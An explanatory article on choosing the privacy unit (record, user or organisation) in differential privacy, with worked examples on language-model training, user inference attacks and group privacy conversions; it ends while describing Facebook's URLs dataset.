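# Choosing the privacy unit for differentially private data release: single records, users or organisations

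## Differential privacy and the unit it protects

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much a random procedure's output can change when one fixed portion of its input data changes. That portion, called the privacy unit, may be a single record, everything one user contributed, or everything one organisation contributed. The data publisher chooses the unit. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues proposed the definition in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. The US Census Bureau later built a variant into OnTheMap, a public mapping tool, and software companies have since used DP to gather browser statistics and train machine-learning models.

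The older way to publish data about people is to delete their names. Suppose a hospital removes names from its admissions table but keeps date of birth, postcode and sex because researchers need them. Few people in one postcode share a date of birth and a sex, so a neighbour who knows those facts about a patient can find the patient's row and read the diagnosis. Anyone with a membership list that has names and the same three columns can identify thousands of patients at once. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2026), a practical guide written mostly at Google, calls this a data linkage attack. It describes this kind of anonymisation as fragile because a publisher cannot foresee every way others will query or link the data.

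Published totals can still reveal information about individuals. If a clinic reports 41 HIV-positive patients on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, a reader who knows which patient registered in between can infer that patient's status. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in the journal version of the 2006 paper, recount a more general result by Dinur and Nissim that an attacker can rebuild almost the whole database from overly accurate answers to too many counting questions. Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that the problem remains even when the publisher has perfect control over access to the raw data, because the statistics themselves leak information.

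DP promises that each output is about as likely with a given person's data as without it. A publisher cannot promise that readers will learn nothing about any individual, because a release that revealed nothing about any individual would reveal nothing about the database either, as Damien Desfontaines explains in the doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an observer knows to be a smoker. If a differentially private study shows that smoking is linked to lung disease, the observer will conclude that Alice is at high risk. DP does not count this as a breach, because the observer would have reached the same conclusion had Alice stayed out of the study.

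### The definition

Let M be the random procedure, let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets (two datasets that differ in exactly one privacy unit), and let S be any set of possible outputs. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The chance of getting a given kind of output from one dataset is at most e^ε times the chance of getting it from the other, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds if the datasets are swapped, so when δ is zero, the ratio of the two chances lies between e^−ε and e^ε.

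The factor e^ε also limits how far an observer's odds can shift. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's data and wants to find out whether Alice's was included. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the output's probability with her data to its probability without it, so no output can change the odds by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a 50% suspicion can rise to 73% at most, and a 1% suspicion to 2.7%. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and the 1% suspicion could in principle rise above 99%.

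Opinions on acceptable values of ε have loosened over time. In *Differential Privacy in New Settings*, Dwork (2010) had in mind 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases the natural logarithm of 2 or 3, which lets the odds double or triple. Ponomareva and colleagues call values below one strong and values below ten reasonable. They also note that the definition assumes an attacker who may hold every other record, while a real attacker often sees only the finished release. That is a fair reason to tolerate a larger ε, but it relies on a guess about attackers that a small ε makes unnecessary.

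The second number, δ, allows for rare failures. Publishers usually set it below one divided by the number of privacy units in the dataset; one common formula, 1/n^1.1, gives about three in a million for 100,000 users. It has to be this small because a procedure that releases each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise withholds it, satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet exposes one record on average when δ = 1/n. Dwork and colleagues discuss a scheme of this type and find its "lottery" philosophy unpalatable.

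### Neighbouring datasets

People, accounts and rows enter the inequality only through the definition of "neighbouring" datasets. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the *unit of privacy* as "the choice of definition for neighboring datasets". The same procedure, with the same amount of noise, therefore has different guarantees for different units. If it satisfies ε = 1 for single messages, a user who sent fifty messages has a much weaker guarantee, which can be calculated using a theorem called group privacy.

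A complete description of neighbours also needs an adjacency rule, which fixes how the two datasets may differ in the one unit:

- Add-or-remove: one dataset contains a unit that the other lacks.
- Replace-one: both datasets have the same number of units, and one unit has different contents.
- Zero-out: a blank dummy stands in for one unit's data.

A replace-one guarantee is about twice as strong as the other two at the same ε. Replacing Alice's data with Bob's is the same as removing Alice and then adding Bob. Under an add-or-remove guarantee, each step can change the chance of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so the two steps together can change it by up to e^2ε. A publisher who reports ε = 1 under add-or-remove has promised only ε = 2 under replace-one.

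The factor of two is a rule of thumb that applies in only one direction, because replace-one hides what a unit contains but not how many units there are. Desfontaines notes in *A glossary of differential privacy terms* that a publisher using replace-one can release the exact number of records whatever the value of ε. Where mere presence is sensitive, as in a register of addiction patients, someone who knows all the other names could use the exact total to learn whether the last person is on the list.

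### Sensitivity and noise

The usual way to achieve DP for a number is to add random noise, and sensitivity determines how much. The sensitivity of a result f is the most it can change between neighbours:

Δf = max |f(D) − f(D′)|.

The maximum is taken over all possible neighbouring datasets, so the publisher cannot calculate it from the actual dataset alone. Dwork and colleagues proved that adding noise from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δf/ε gives ε-differential privacy, with δ = 0. This distribution has density e^(−|y|/b)/(2b), which peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides, and its standard deviation is √2 times b.

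Suppose a health service holds one row per patient and wants to publish, at ε = 1, how many of its patients reported a fever this week. The true count is 400. Adding or removing a patient changes the count by at most one, so the sensitivity is 1 and the noise has scale 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and exceeds 3 in either direction about 5% of the time.

Suppose the published figure is 401.3. If the true count is 400, the noise is 1.3, which has density 0.136. If one of the feverish patients had stayed out of the data, the true count would have been 399 and the noise 2.3, which has density 0.050. The ratio of the two densities is e^1, or about 2.7, which is the most the definition permits, and no other published figure would give a larger ratio. The size of the noise does not depend on the number of patients, so it hardly affects a count of 400 but can make a count of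 3 useless.

The adjacency rule also affects sensitivity. In a histogram of patients by age band, adding a patient raises one bar by one, while replacing a patient can lower one bar by one and raise another by one. Dwork and colleagues gave the histogram a sensitivity of 2 in 2006, under replace-one, and 1 in 2016, under add-or-remove. The single fever count has sensitivity 1 under both rules, so the stronger rule requires no extra noise for it.

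Two further properties make DP practical. Post-processing means that anything an analyst derives from a DP output without going back to the original data keeps the same guarantee. Composition means that running two procedures with guarantees ε₁ and ε₂ on the same data gives a combined guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂ at worst.

### Synthetic data

DP synthetic data are artificial records that a differentially private procedure generates from real ones. For a table, a publisher might measure noisy counts and then build artificial rows to match them. For text, the publisher might train a language model on real messages with a DP training method and then use the model to generate new ones. Only the measuring or training step uses the real data. Everything after it is post-processing, so the artificial records have the same ε, δ and privacy unit as that step.

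Ponomareva and colleagues warn that synthetic data are not inherently private, contrary to a common belief. Generative models can memorise training records and, without DP, may produce near-copies of them. The DP guarantee is a property of the procedure that generates the data, so inspecting the synthetic records cannot establish that it holds or show whether the protected unit was a message or a user. Releasing synthetic records does have an advantage over releasing the model, because the publisher can delete the model or keep it private so that outsiders cannot extract training data by prompting it.

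### Candidate units

The table below lists seven messages to a health-advice chatbot that two firms offer their staff.

| Message | Day | User | Household | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Ana | Elm Street | Firm A |
| 2 | Monday | Ana | Elm Street | Firm A |
| 3 | Tuesday | Ana | Elm Street | Firm A |
| 4 | Tuesday | Ben | Elm Street | Firm B |
| 5 | Tuesday | Cho | Oak Street | Firm A |
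| 6 | Wednesday | Cho | Oak Street | Firm A |
| 7 | Wednesday | Dev | Fir Street | Firm B |

If the unit is a record, a neighbouring dataset could lack only message 2. If the unit is a user-day, it could lack messages 1 and 2, which are everything Ana sent on Monday. If the unit is a user, it could lack all three of Ana's messages. If the unit is a household, it could lack Ben's message as well, and if the unit is an organisation, it could lack all five messages from Firm A. Larger units do not always contain smaller ones. Ana and Ben share a home but work for different firms, so protecting each employer's data as a whole does not protect the household as a whole.

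Suppose the publisher releases the number of messages at ε = 1 under add-or-remove, with a contribution bound (a cap on how many records one unit may supply) equal to the size of the largest unit of each kind in the table. The sensitivity is then 1 for records, 2 for user-days, 3 for users, 4 for households and 5 for organisations. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 1.4 for records to 7.1 for organisations, which is as large as the count.

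In a collection of documents, a "record" can mean a whole document or a paragraph. Desfontaines catalogues much smaller units, down to one attribute of a record or one bit of an attribute. At the other extreme is "free lunch privacy", which treats any two datasets as neighbours and so protects everything but leaves the output almost useless. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting the user or something larger whenever possible. They accept smaller units such as the user-month for some applications, particularly when the publisher also tests the release against realistic attacks.

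### Where the distinction came from

The founders of differential privacy pictured a database with one row per person, so they had little reason to dwell on the privacy unit. They called their 2006 definition ε-indistinguishability, and Michael Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy". *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) introduced the version with δ.

In a data stream, one person can have many entries. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms*, considered a log of search queries, each with the IP address it came from. Event-level privacy makes it hard to tell from the output whether a particular query from a given address occurred, while user-level privacy makes it hard to tell whether the address ever appeared in the log. Formally, two streams are user-level neighbours if deleting every occurrence of one user from both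 leaves them identical. The paper describes event-level privacy as "much weaker". NIST uses *event-level privacy* to mean protection of a single transaction or row, so in practice event-level, record-level and example-level DP refer to much the same privacy unit.

One of the 2010 algorithms estimates what fraction of all possible users appear in a stream at least once, and its user-level protection holds however active a user is. The algorithm keeps one bit for each user in a sample, initially set by a fair coin flip. Each time that user appears, the algorithm redraws the bit, setting it to 1 with probability 1/2 + ε/4. The bit has the same distribution after a hundred appearances as after one, so it reveals nothing about how often the user appeared and very little about whether the user appeared at all. Across many users, the slight excess of ones is still enough to give a good estimate.

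Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, describe when the weaker guarantee is enough. Each person who uses a website to check for H1N1 flu symptoms can be expected to visit about once, so hiding a single visit hides nearly everything the site holds about that person. A search engine's users return many times. If one of them causes many of the events that a running counter records, an accurate count will be noticeably higher because of that person, even though the counter hides each individual event.

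## What protecting one record at a time leaves exposed

Example-level DP gives little protection to a person with many records. Near and colleagues worked through an extreme case in the December 2023 draft of the NIST guidelines. NIST said the changes in the final version of March 2025 made the draft's language more precise.

In the draft's example, Customer X buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes a café sells in October. An attacker who knows what everyone else bought wants to find out whether X bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Suppose the café publishes the total at ε = 1 and protects single transactions. The noise rarely exceeds 3, so the attacker subtracts the other customers' 22 lattes from the published figure and gets roughly 610. The release still satisfies event-level DP, which makes neighbouring datasets, those that differ by one transaction, hard to distinguish, such as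 632 sales and 633. The attacker's two hypotheses differ by at least 172 transactions, so ε = 1 does not describe how well the output hides which is true.

With the user as the unit, two datasets that differ only in X's purchase history are neighbours. The café would need noise proportional to the most lattes it counts for any one customer. If it counts up to 610, the noise has a standard deviation of about 863, which is more than the total. If it counts only 30 per customer, the standard deviation falls to about 42, but the total falls to 52. The café cannot publish an accurate total and also hide X's purchases, because X accounts for nearly all of the total.

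Near and colleagues suggest a general test. The publisher describes a possible harm as two hypotheses that an attacker would like to tell apart, then checks whether the corresponding datasets are neighbours. They apply event-level privacy to three other kinds of data:

- In website logs, it protects a single visit to an address but not repeat visits.
- In taxi records, it protects a single trip but not a passenger's common destinations, such as home or work.
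- In smart-meter data, it protects a single reading but not trends in electricity use, such as those from Bitcoin mining equipment.

In the meter case, one reading can be a very small part of the pattern. Suppose a supplier takes a reading every half hour, caps each at 5 kilowatt-hours, and publishes a street's monthly total at ε = 1 per reading. The noise has a standard deviation of about 7 kilowatt-hours. A mining rig that draws 3 kilowatts adds only 1.5 kilowatt-hours to each reading, but over 30 days it adds 2,160 to the total. A neighbour who compares the total with last month's will see the jump, and may know which house is probably responsible. In all these cases the sensitive fact is a habit made up of repeated events.

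### What counts as an example in text

A coffee sale or a meter reading is clearly a single record, but text can be divided into records in many ways. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training software arranges the tokens into sequences no longer than the context length, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) define a record as one of these sequences.

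DP-SGD is the usual algorithm for training with DP. At each step it takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, a list of numbers that describes how the example would change the model. It clips the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a limit C, then adds them together and adds noise in proportion to C. Clipping caps the influence of whatever the software treats as one example, so, as Ponomareva and colleagues point out, the privacy unit depends largely on how the publisher divides text into examples.

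Suppose a publisher has 10,000 encyclopedia articles of 20 paragraphs each. If it treats each paragraph as an example instead of each article, it has 200,000 examples and the noise makes the released data less inaccurate, but the guarantee hides only a paragraph rather than a whole article. An illness that a biography mentions in three paragraphs then has weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. Ponomareva and colleagues call performance comparisons across such different units largely meaningless. They also report that most papers on DP synthetic text do not discuss the unit, which suggests that those papers protect single examples.

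Context length can have the same effect. A 4,000-token essay fits into one sequence if the limit is 8,192 tokens but needs at least four if the limit is 1,024. An engineer who shortens the sequences to save memory may reduce the protected unit from a whole essay to about a quarter of one without changing ε.

Packing puts several short documents into one sequence to avoid wasting computation on blank space. Suppose letters A and B share a sequence, and the software clips their combined gradient to length C. Removing the whole sequence changes the sum of gradients by at most C. Removing only letter A replaces the clipped gradient for both letters with the clipped gradient for B alone. These two gradients can point in opposite directions, so the sum can change by as much as 2C. Noise calibrated to C is then half the amount needed to protect letter A at the stated ε. Ponomareva and colleagues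 make a similar comparison for packed documents that can influence one another during training. They recommend leaving packing off with off-the-shelf DP software unless the publisher adjusts the calculation.

Splitting creates the opposite problem, where one letter can become two examples. A common method joins documents end to end and cuts the result at fixed intervals, so a cut can fall in the middle of a letter. The cuts also depend on everything that comes earlier. Deleting one letter would move every later cut and change many sequences at once, whereas replacing it with blanks would leave the other sequences unchanged. Some packing programs also group documents by similarity, so the contents of one document affect which others share its sequence.

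None of these choices appears in ε or δ, and general descriptions of DP often don't specify them either. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), about the SwiftKey phone keyboard, explains DP as a limit on the influence of "a single data point". A person may use a keyboard hundreds of times a day, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether a data point is one snippet of typing or everything from one user. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) names its unit, the prompt, in the title.

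### VaultGemma's 1,024-token unit

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's publicly released language model of the same name, which has one billion parameters and was trained from scratch with DP on the same 13 trillion tokens as the earlier Gemma 2 27B. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, under the zero-out adjacency rule. The team chose this sequence length, which sets the size of the privacy unit, to save computing power so that it could train on the larger batches that DP needs.

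The team's software could pack several documents into one sequence or split one document across several, so sequences do not correspond one-to-one with documents. The team also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units.

Consider a 3,000-token web page about a named person. Each copy spans three or four sequences, depending on where the cuts fall. If the page appears seven times, its contents occupy between 21 and 28 privacy units, and the ε of 2 applies to each unit separately. If a short letter shares a sequence with other documents, removing only the letter means replacing the sequence instead of blanking it out. By the argument about adjacency rules in the previous section, ε for that change can be as high as 4.

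Sinha and colleagues clearly state that their privacy unit is a sequence, but their introduction presents DP pretraining as a way for a model to learn without being "overly influenced by any single document or user's data". The sequence-level guarantee supports this broader claim only for a document or user whose text falls entirely within one sequence.

To test for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of edits. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model trained without DP. This is good evidence that VaultGemma does not copy passages from its training text, one of the main risks of releasing a language model. The test would not reveal whether the model had learned a fact about someone from many pages that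 expressed it in different words.

Even with this limited unit, VaultGemma scored only 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 39.8% for a similar-sized Gemma 3 model trained without DP. Sinha and colleagues liken its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Protecting users with the same method would require a large number of users. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), the basis for the training plan, notes that its experiments resemble user-level DP more closely than example-level DP. They fit a case in which a fixed number of users each supply an endless stream of fresh text. The data budget is then the number of users, however much each one writes.

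### Detecting whether a person's writing was used

The best-known test of what a language model reveals about its training data is membership inference, in which an attacker who has a particular text tries to determine whether the model trained on it. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) studies whether an attacker can determine if the model trained on anything a particular person wrote. The attacker needs only some other samples of that person's writing, such as emails the person sent them. A successful attack could itself be harmful if, for instance, a company had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a specialised collection of text) using only writing by people with a rare disease.

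The attacker takes m samples, x₁ to x_m, and looks up how probable the fine-tuned model p_θ considers each one. The attacker then does the same with a reference model p_ref, such as the original model before fine-tuning, and calculates an average score:

T = (1/m) · Σ log [p_θ(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ)].

The attacker needs the reference model because predictable text is probable under almost any model. A high score means that fine-tuning made this person's kind of writing more probable. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the person took part.

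Kandpal and colleagues also analysed an idealised case in which both models match their data perfectly. Let α be the user's share of the data, D the distribution of the user's writing, and D₋ the distribution of everyone else's. With unlimited samples, the average score then satisfies

log α + KL(D‖D₋) < T ≤ α · χ²(D‖D₋),

where KL and χ² are two standard measures of how far one distribution differs from another. The attack should therefore work best on people who supply a large share of the data or write distinctively.

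The researchers fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an openly available language model, on three collections. They trained on some users' data and held out other users for comparison, then tested the attack. The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen participant higher than a randomly chosen non-participant. Guessing would give 50%.

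| Collection | What counts as a user | Users | Median texts per user | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender's address | 136 | 279 | 88% |
| CC News articles | Web domain | 2,839 | 87 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | Username | 5,194 | 144 | 56% |

The Enron senders were the easiest to detect. There were few of them, so each supplied a large share of the data, and their emails contained names and signatures. The attacker reached 73% with a single email per sender. The typical Reddit user supplied more texts than the typical news site but was harder to detect, so the number of texts alone does not determine the risk.

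To measure how the number of records affects the attack, the researchers created artificial users by inserting a shared phrase into all of a real user's texts. On CC News, the attack reached 77% against artificial users with 100 documents each but fell almost to chance when each had five. With 100 documents, a shared phrase of only five tokens raised the figure from 63% to 69%, so an email signature could make a person noticeably easier to detect. Clipping gradients without adding noise made no difference.

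Kandpal and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the Enron emails with example-level DP, using δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Measure | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 32 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 64.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Participants detected at 1% false alarms | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Participants detected at 5% false alarms | 11.8% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Prediction error (validation loss) | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.43 |

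Example-level DP clearly reduced the attack's overall success, but the formal guarantee may not be the reason, because AUROC hardly changed while ε varied by a factor of sixteen. DP training may instead have taught the model less about everyone. After a third of one pass through the data, ordinary training had already reached a lower error than the ε = 32 model. Even at ε = 2, the guarantee gives almost no protection to a sender with 279 emails.

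The row for 1% false alarms shows that an attacker who wanted to be nearly certain could still detect some participants despite DP. The percentages are all multiples of 1/68, which fits an even split of the 136 senders into participants and non-participants. If so, the attack detected three participants without DP and six or seven with it. Those numbers are too small to show that DP helped the attacker.

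These experiments date from 2023 and used models far smaller than those now in wide use. On CC News, the attack worked about equally well against models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but two sizes and one dataset are a weak basis for predictions about much larger models. GPT-Neo's pretraining data also included some of the same text, which the researchers expected to weaken their attack. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) still called the practical effectiveness of DP fine-tuning on large language models unclear, especially across different fine-tuning methods, and described the protection in terms of individual data points.

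The weakness also affects people unequally. Chua and colleagues prepared a larger set of Enron emails, with 240,173 training records, in which half the senders had no more than two records and the most prolific had 5,049. The same example-level ε therefore protects one record, which is at least half of what a typical sender contributed but about 0.02% of what the most prolific one did.

### When one record is enough

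When each person supplies one record, as in a survey that accepts one response per person, example-level and user-level DP are the same. Ponomareva and colleagues treat this case as equivalent to user-level DP when they recommend values of ε. A publisher with several records per user can achieve the same equivalence by keeping only one record for each user, although this may discard most of the data.

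The publisher needs to check that each person still has only one record when training begins. A hospital might select one discharge letter per patient and then use software that cuts long letters into three sequences. A patient with a long letter would then have three privacy units, even though the original table had one row per patient. Someone who registered twice would also have more than one. Emails and group chats are harder to handle because one record can concern several people. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a separate definition.

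Example-level DP can also be a reasonable choice when the main concern is that a model will reproduce a particular document. VaultGemma's memorisation test addressed that concern. But Ponomareva and colleagues judge example-level protection to have limited meaning in most real applications. Their example is a banking assistant whose users may mention the same account number in many conversations. Protecting each conversation separately may not stop a model from learning the number.

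### Protecting single facts

Some researchers think that user-level DP protects too much. Asi, Duchi and Javidbakht (2022) observe in *Element Level Differential Privacy* that it hides the difference between someone who sends hundreds of emails a day and someone who has never typed a word. They think it is often acceptable to reveal that a person uses a phone, as long as nobody can learn any particular thing the person did with it. They also argue that, because strong guarantees require heavy noise, publishers tend to choose values of ε so large that their meaning is unclear.

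Their alternative begins by sorting all possible data into clusters, called elements. For text messages, each word in the dictionary might be an element. For browsing histories, each website might be one. The distance between two users is the number of elements in which their data differ:

d(x, x′) = number of clusters c₁, …, c_K whose contents differ between x and x′.

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in only one element of one user's data. That element can differ by any amount. If all the data belongs to a single cluster, the definition becomes ordinary user-level DP.

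Asi and colleagues consider someone who sends the message "Hello!" 50 times. Event-level DP allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of up to e^(50ε) from that for an otherwise identical user who never sent it. At ε = 0.1, that factor is about 148. Element-level DP, with the phrase as an element, limits the factor to e^ε, or about 1.1, however many times the person sent it.

The definition can also greatly reduce the noise. Suppose a publisher wants the average number of times that people use each word, and each of n users contributes m words. User-level DP adds an error whose square grows with m²/n². For element-level DP, the corresponding term is

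(m²P² + log² m + log² n) / n²,

where P is the share of words that belong to the most common element. With a million users, 1,000 words each and P = 1%, the second term is about 3,000 times smaller than the first, ignoring constants. The typical noise would be about 50 times smaller.

That saving depends on publishing many counts that each reflect a small part of a person's data, so it doesn't apply to the café's latte total. If lattes are one element, element-level DP hides how many Customer X bought. But all 610 still affect the same published number, so the café needs as much noise as it would under user-level DP.

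Element-level DP gives weaker protection to facts that show up in several elements. Suppose each website is an element, and a person with cancer visits a hospital's site, a patient charity, a wig shop and a support forum. Element-level DP limits what anyone can learn about visits to each site individually. But this person's data differs in four elements from that of someone who visited none of these sites, so the probability of an output can change by a factor of up to e^(4ε), or about 55 at ε = 1. The method also doesn't suit the mining rig, which raises every meter reading and so affects all 24 elements if each hour of the day is an element.

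The publisher therefore has to know in advance which facts are sensitive and how they will appear in the data. This is plausible for a table of website visits but much harder for free text, where someone can reveal an illness without naming it. Ponomareva and colleagues consider an even more precise unit, a single secret, but conclude that it is currently unrealistic because software would have to recognise every secret and where it begins and ends. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025).

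User inference is also hard to prevent because it does not depend on any single fact. A person's style affects the counts of hundreds or thousands of words. Someone who used 2,000 different words is 2,000 elements away from someone who wrote nothing, so element-level DP gives no useful limit on detecting that person's participation. Asi and colleagues accept this because owning a phone is rarely sensitive. Their argument does not apply to a model fine-tuned only on data from people with a rare disease, because learning that a person took part reveals their diagnosis.

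## Converting a guarantee for one record into one for many

The group privacy theorem shows how quickly a guarantee for one record weakens when it is extended to cover more records. A publisher who has protected single messages can use the theorem to calculate how well the same release protects a user with 20 messages.

### The group privacy theorem

Suppose Ana has k messages in a dataset D₀. Deleting one gives D₁, deleting another gives D₂, and so on down to D_k, which contains none of her messages. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the record-level guarantee applies at every step. If δ is zero, each step changes the chance of a given output by a factor of at most e^ε, and k steps change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). The guarantee for k records therefore has a privacy parameter of kε.

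*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a release with ε = 0.001 for each action a user takes. A user with 1,000 actions then has roughly a user-level guarantee of ε = 1, and a user with 3,000 has ε = 3. This is weaker than true user-level DP, because the output may reveal that someone is an unusually heavy user.

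When δ is above zero, every step adds another δ, and the factor e^ε multiplies the amounts from the other steps. For two records:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ

= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

For k records, the allowance becomes

δ_k = δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

The last of the k terms in the sum is the largest, so δ_k is at most k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. This bound is easier to remember than the sum but can be several times larger.

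Publishers who add Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise often use zero-concentrated DP, or zCDP, a variant from Bun and Steinke (2016) with a single parameter, ρ. It requires the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of the distance between the two output distributions, to be at most ρα for every α above 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the sensitivity. Since k records can change a count by k times as much as one record, ρ becomes k²ρ for a group of k, and the same rule holds for every zCDP procedure. This broadly agrees with the rule for ε, because ε is roughly proportional to the square root of ρ when ρ is small.

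### A user with 20 records

Suppose a release has ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁹ for one record. For a user with 20 records, ε is 10. The simple bound gives a δ of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, and the exact sum gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁵.

At ε = 10, the guarantee allows a user's data to multiply the chance of an outcome by up to e^10, or about 22,000. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance without the user's data could therefore have a chance of up to about 2.2% with it. If the chance without the data is already above one in 22,000, the upper limit exceeds 100% and offers no protection.

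Kifer and colleagues explain ε in terms of an attacker's test for whether someone is in the data. Ignoring δ, the test detects a share of participants at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate. With 5% false alarms, it can detect at most about 8% of participants at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 3 the limit is 100%. At ε = 10, an attacker who wants to detect half of the participants must accept a false-alarm rate of at least one in 44,000. That rate would hinder someone who tests ten million people, since it means over 200 false alarms on average, but it would hardly matter to someone who suspects that one particular colleague is in the data.

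The new δ is also too large by the usual standard, since both values exceed the ceiling of 10⁻⁵ for a dataset of 100,000 users. A procedure that released each user's data in full with probability equal to the higher value would expose 27 users on average. A δ of one in a billion, which looks very safe for a single record, is therefore too large for 20 records at this ε.

### Dividing ε and δ by the number of records

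A publisher who wants a user-level guarantee can also work back from the target ε and δ. If each user has at most b records, a common shorthand is to run a record-level procedure at ε/b and δ/b. This is correct when δ is zero. Otherwise the final ε is right but the final δ is higher than the target.

Suppose the target is ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for users with up to 20 records. The shorthand gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each record. By the theorem, the user-level δ is then 1.7 × 10⁻³, about 1,700 times the target. To meet the target, the publisher would need a record-level δ of about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹. With a stricter target of ε = 1, the user-level δ is only 1.7 times too high.

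A contrived program that prints either "yes" or "no" shows that the higher δ can occur. It never prints "yes" if Ana has no records, so a "yes" proves that she is in the data. If she has one record, it prints "yes" with probability δ, and each further record multiplies the probability by e^ε and then adds δ. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the program satisfies DP for single records. With 20 records, it prints "yes" with probability 1.7 × 10⁻³, whereas the shorthand would allow at most 10⁻⁶.

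### When the theorem is too pessimistic

The theorem covers every possible procedure, so its guarantee must hold even when each of the k records shifts the output as far as possible in the same direction. This happens when a publisher adds Laplace noise to a count of messages, since 20 messages change the count by 20. In many other releases the combined effect is smaller.

For Gaussian noise, a publisher can calculate the exact guarantee. Karrer, Kifer and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism*, use the condition

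Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ) ≤ δ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is the distance between the two true results divided by σ. If Ana's 20 records all belong to one count, that distance is 20. If they belong to 20 separate counts, each changes by one and the distance is √20, or about 4.5, by Pythagoras's theorem.

The table applies this condition to Gaussian noise that gives exactly ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁹ for one record.

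| Calculation for 20 records | ε at δ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| Group privacy theorem, simple bound | 10 |
| Exact, all records in one count | 7.7 |
| Exact, each record in a separate count | 1.3 |

The publisher can use the lower figures only if it knows how the procedure combines records. For model training, accounting methods that track a user's examples through the training steps can also give tighter bounds than the theorem.

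### From users back to records

A user-level guarantee does not in general imply a proportionally stronger one for each record. In the 2010 streaming algorithm that keeps one random bit per user, one record can reveal as much as a hundred records from the same user, so ε is the same for both. Dividing ε by the number of records would be correct for a noisy total, where each record has an equal effect, but the publisher has to show that the division is valid for the particular procedure.

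Whether user-level DP protects each record at the same ε depends on how neighbours are defined. If user-level neighbours differ by all of one user's data, deleting one of Ana's three messages counts as two changes, removing all her data and then adding back the other two messages, so the guarantee for that message is only 2ε. *Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) avoids this problem by letting user-level neighbours differ in any subset of one user's records.

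### Facebook's URLs dataset

Facebook converted a privacy guarantee for single actions into one for users in one of the largest datasets ever released for social science. In 2018 it agreed with academic and charitable partners to provide data on social media and elections. They first planned to rely on k-anonymity, which hides each person in a group of at least k similar people, but switched to differential privacy after privacy researchers objected.

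The early 2020 release covered about 38 million web links, each shared publicly on Facebook roughly 100 times or more. It gives the number of users who viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to each link, broken down by month, country, age group and gender, and in the US also by political leaning. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) documents the release in a codebook. According to extracts in *the social science one facebook* (2020), a blog post critical of the project, the codebook defines the privacy unit as a "user-URL-action", such as one user sharing one link. If someone liked the same link several times, Facebook counted only the first like.

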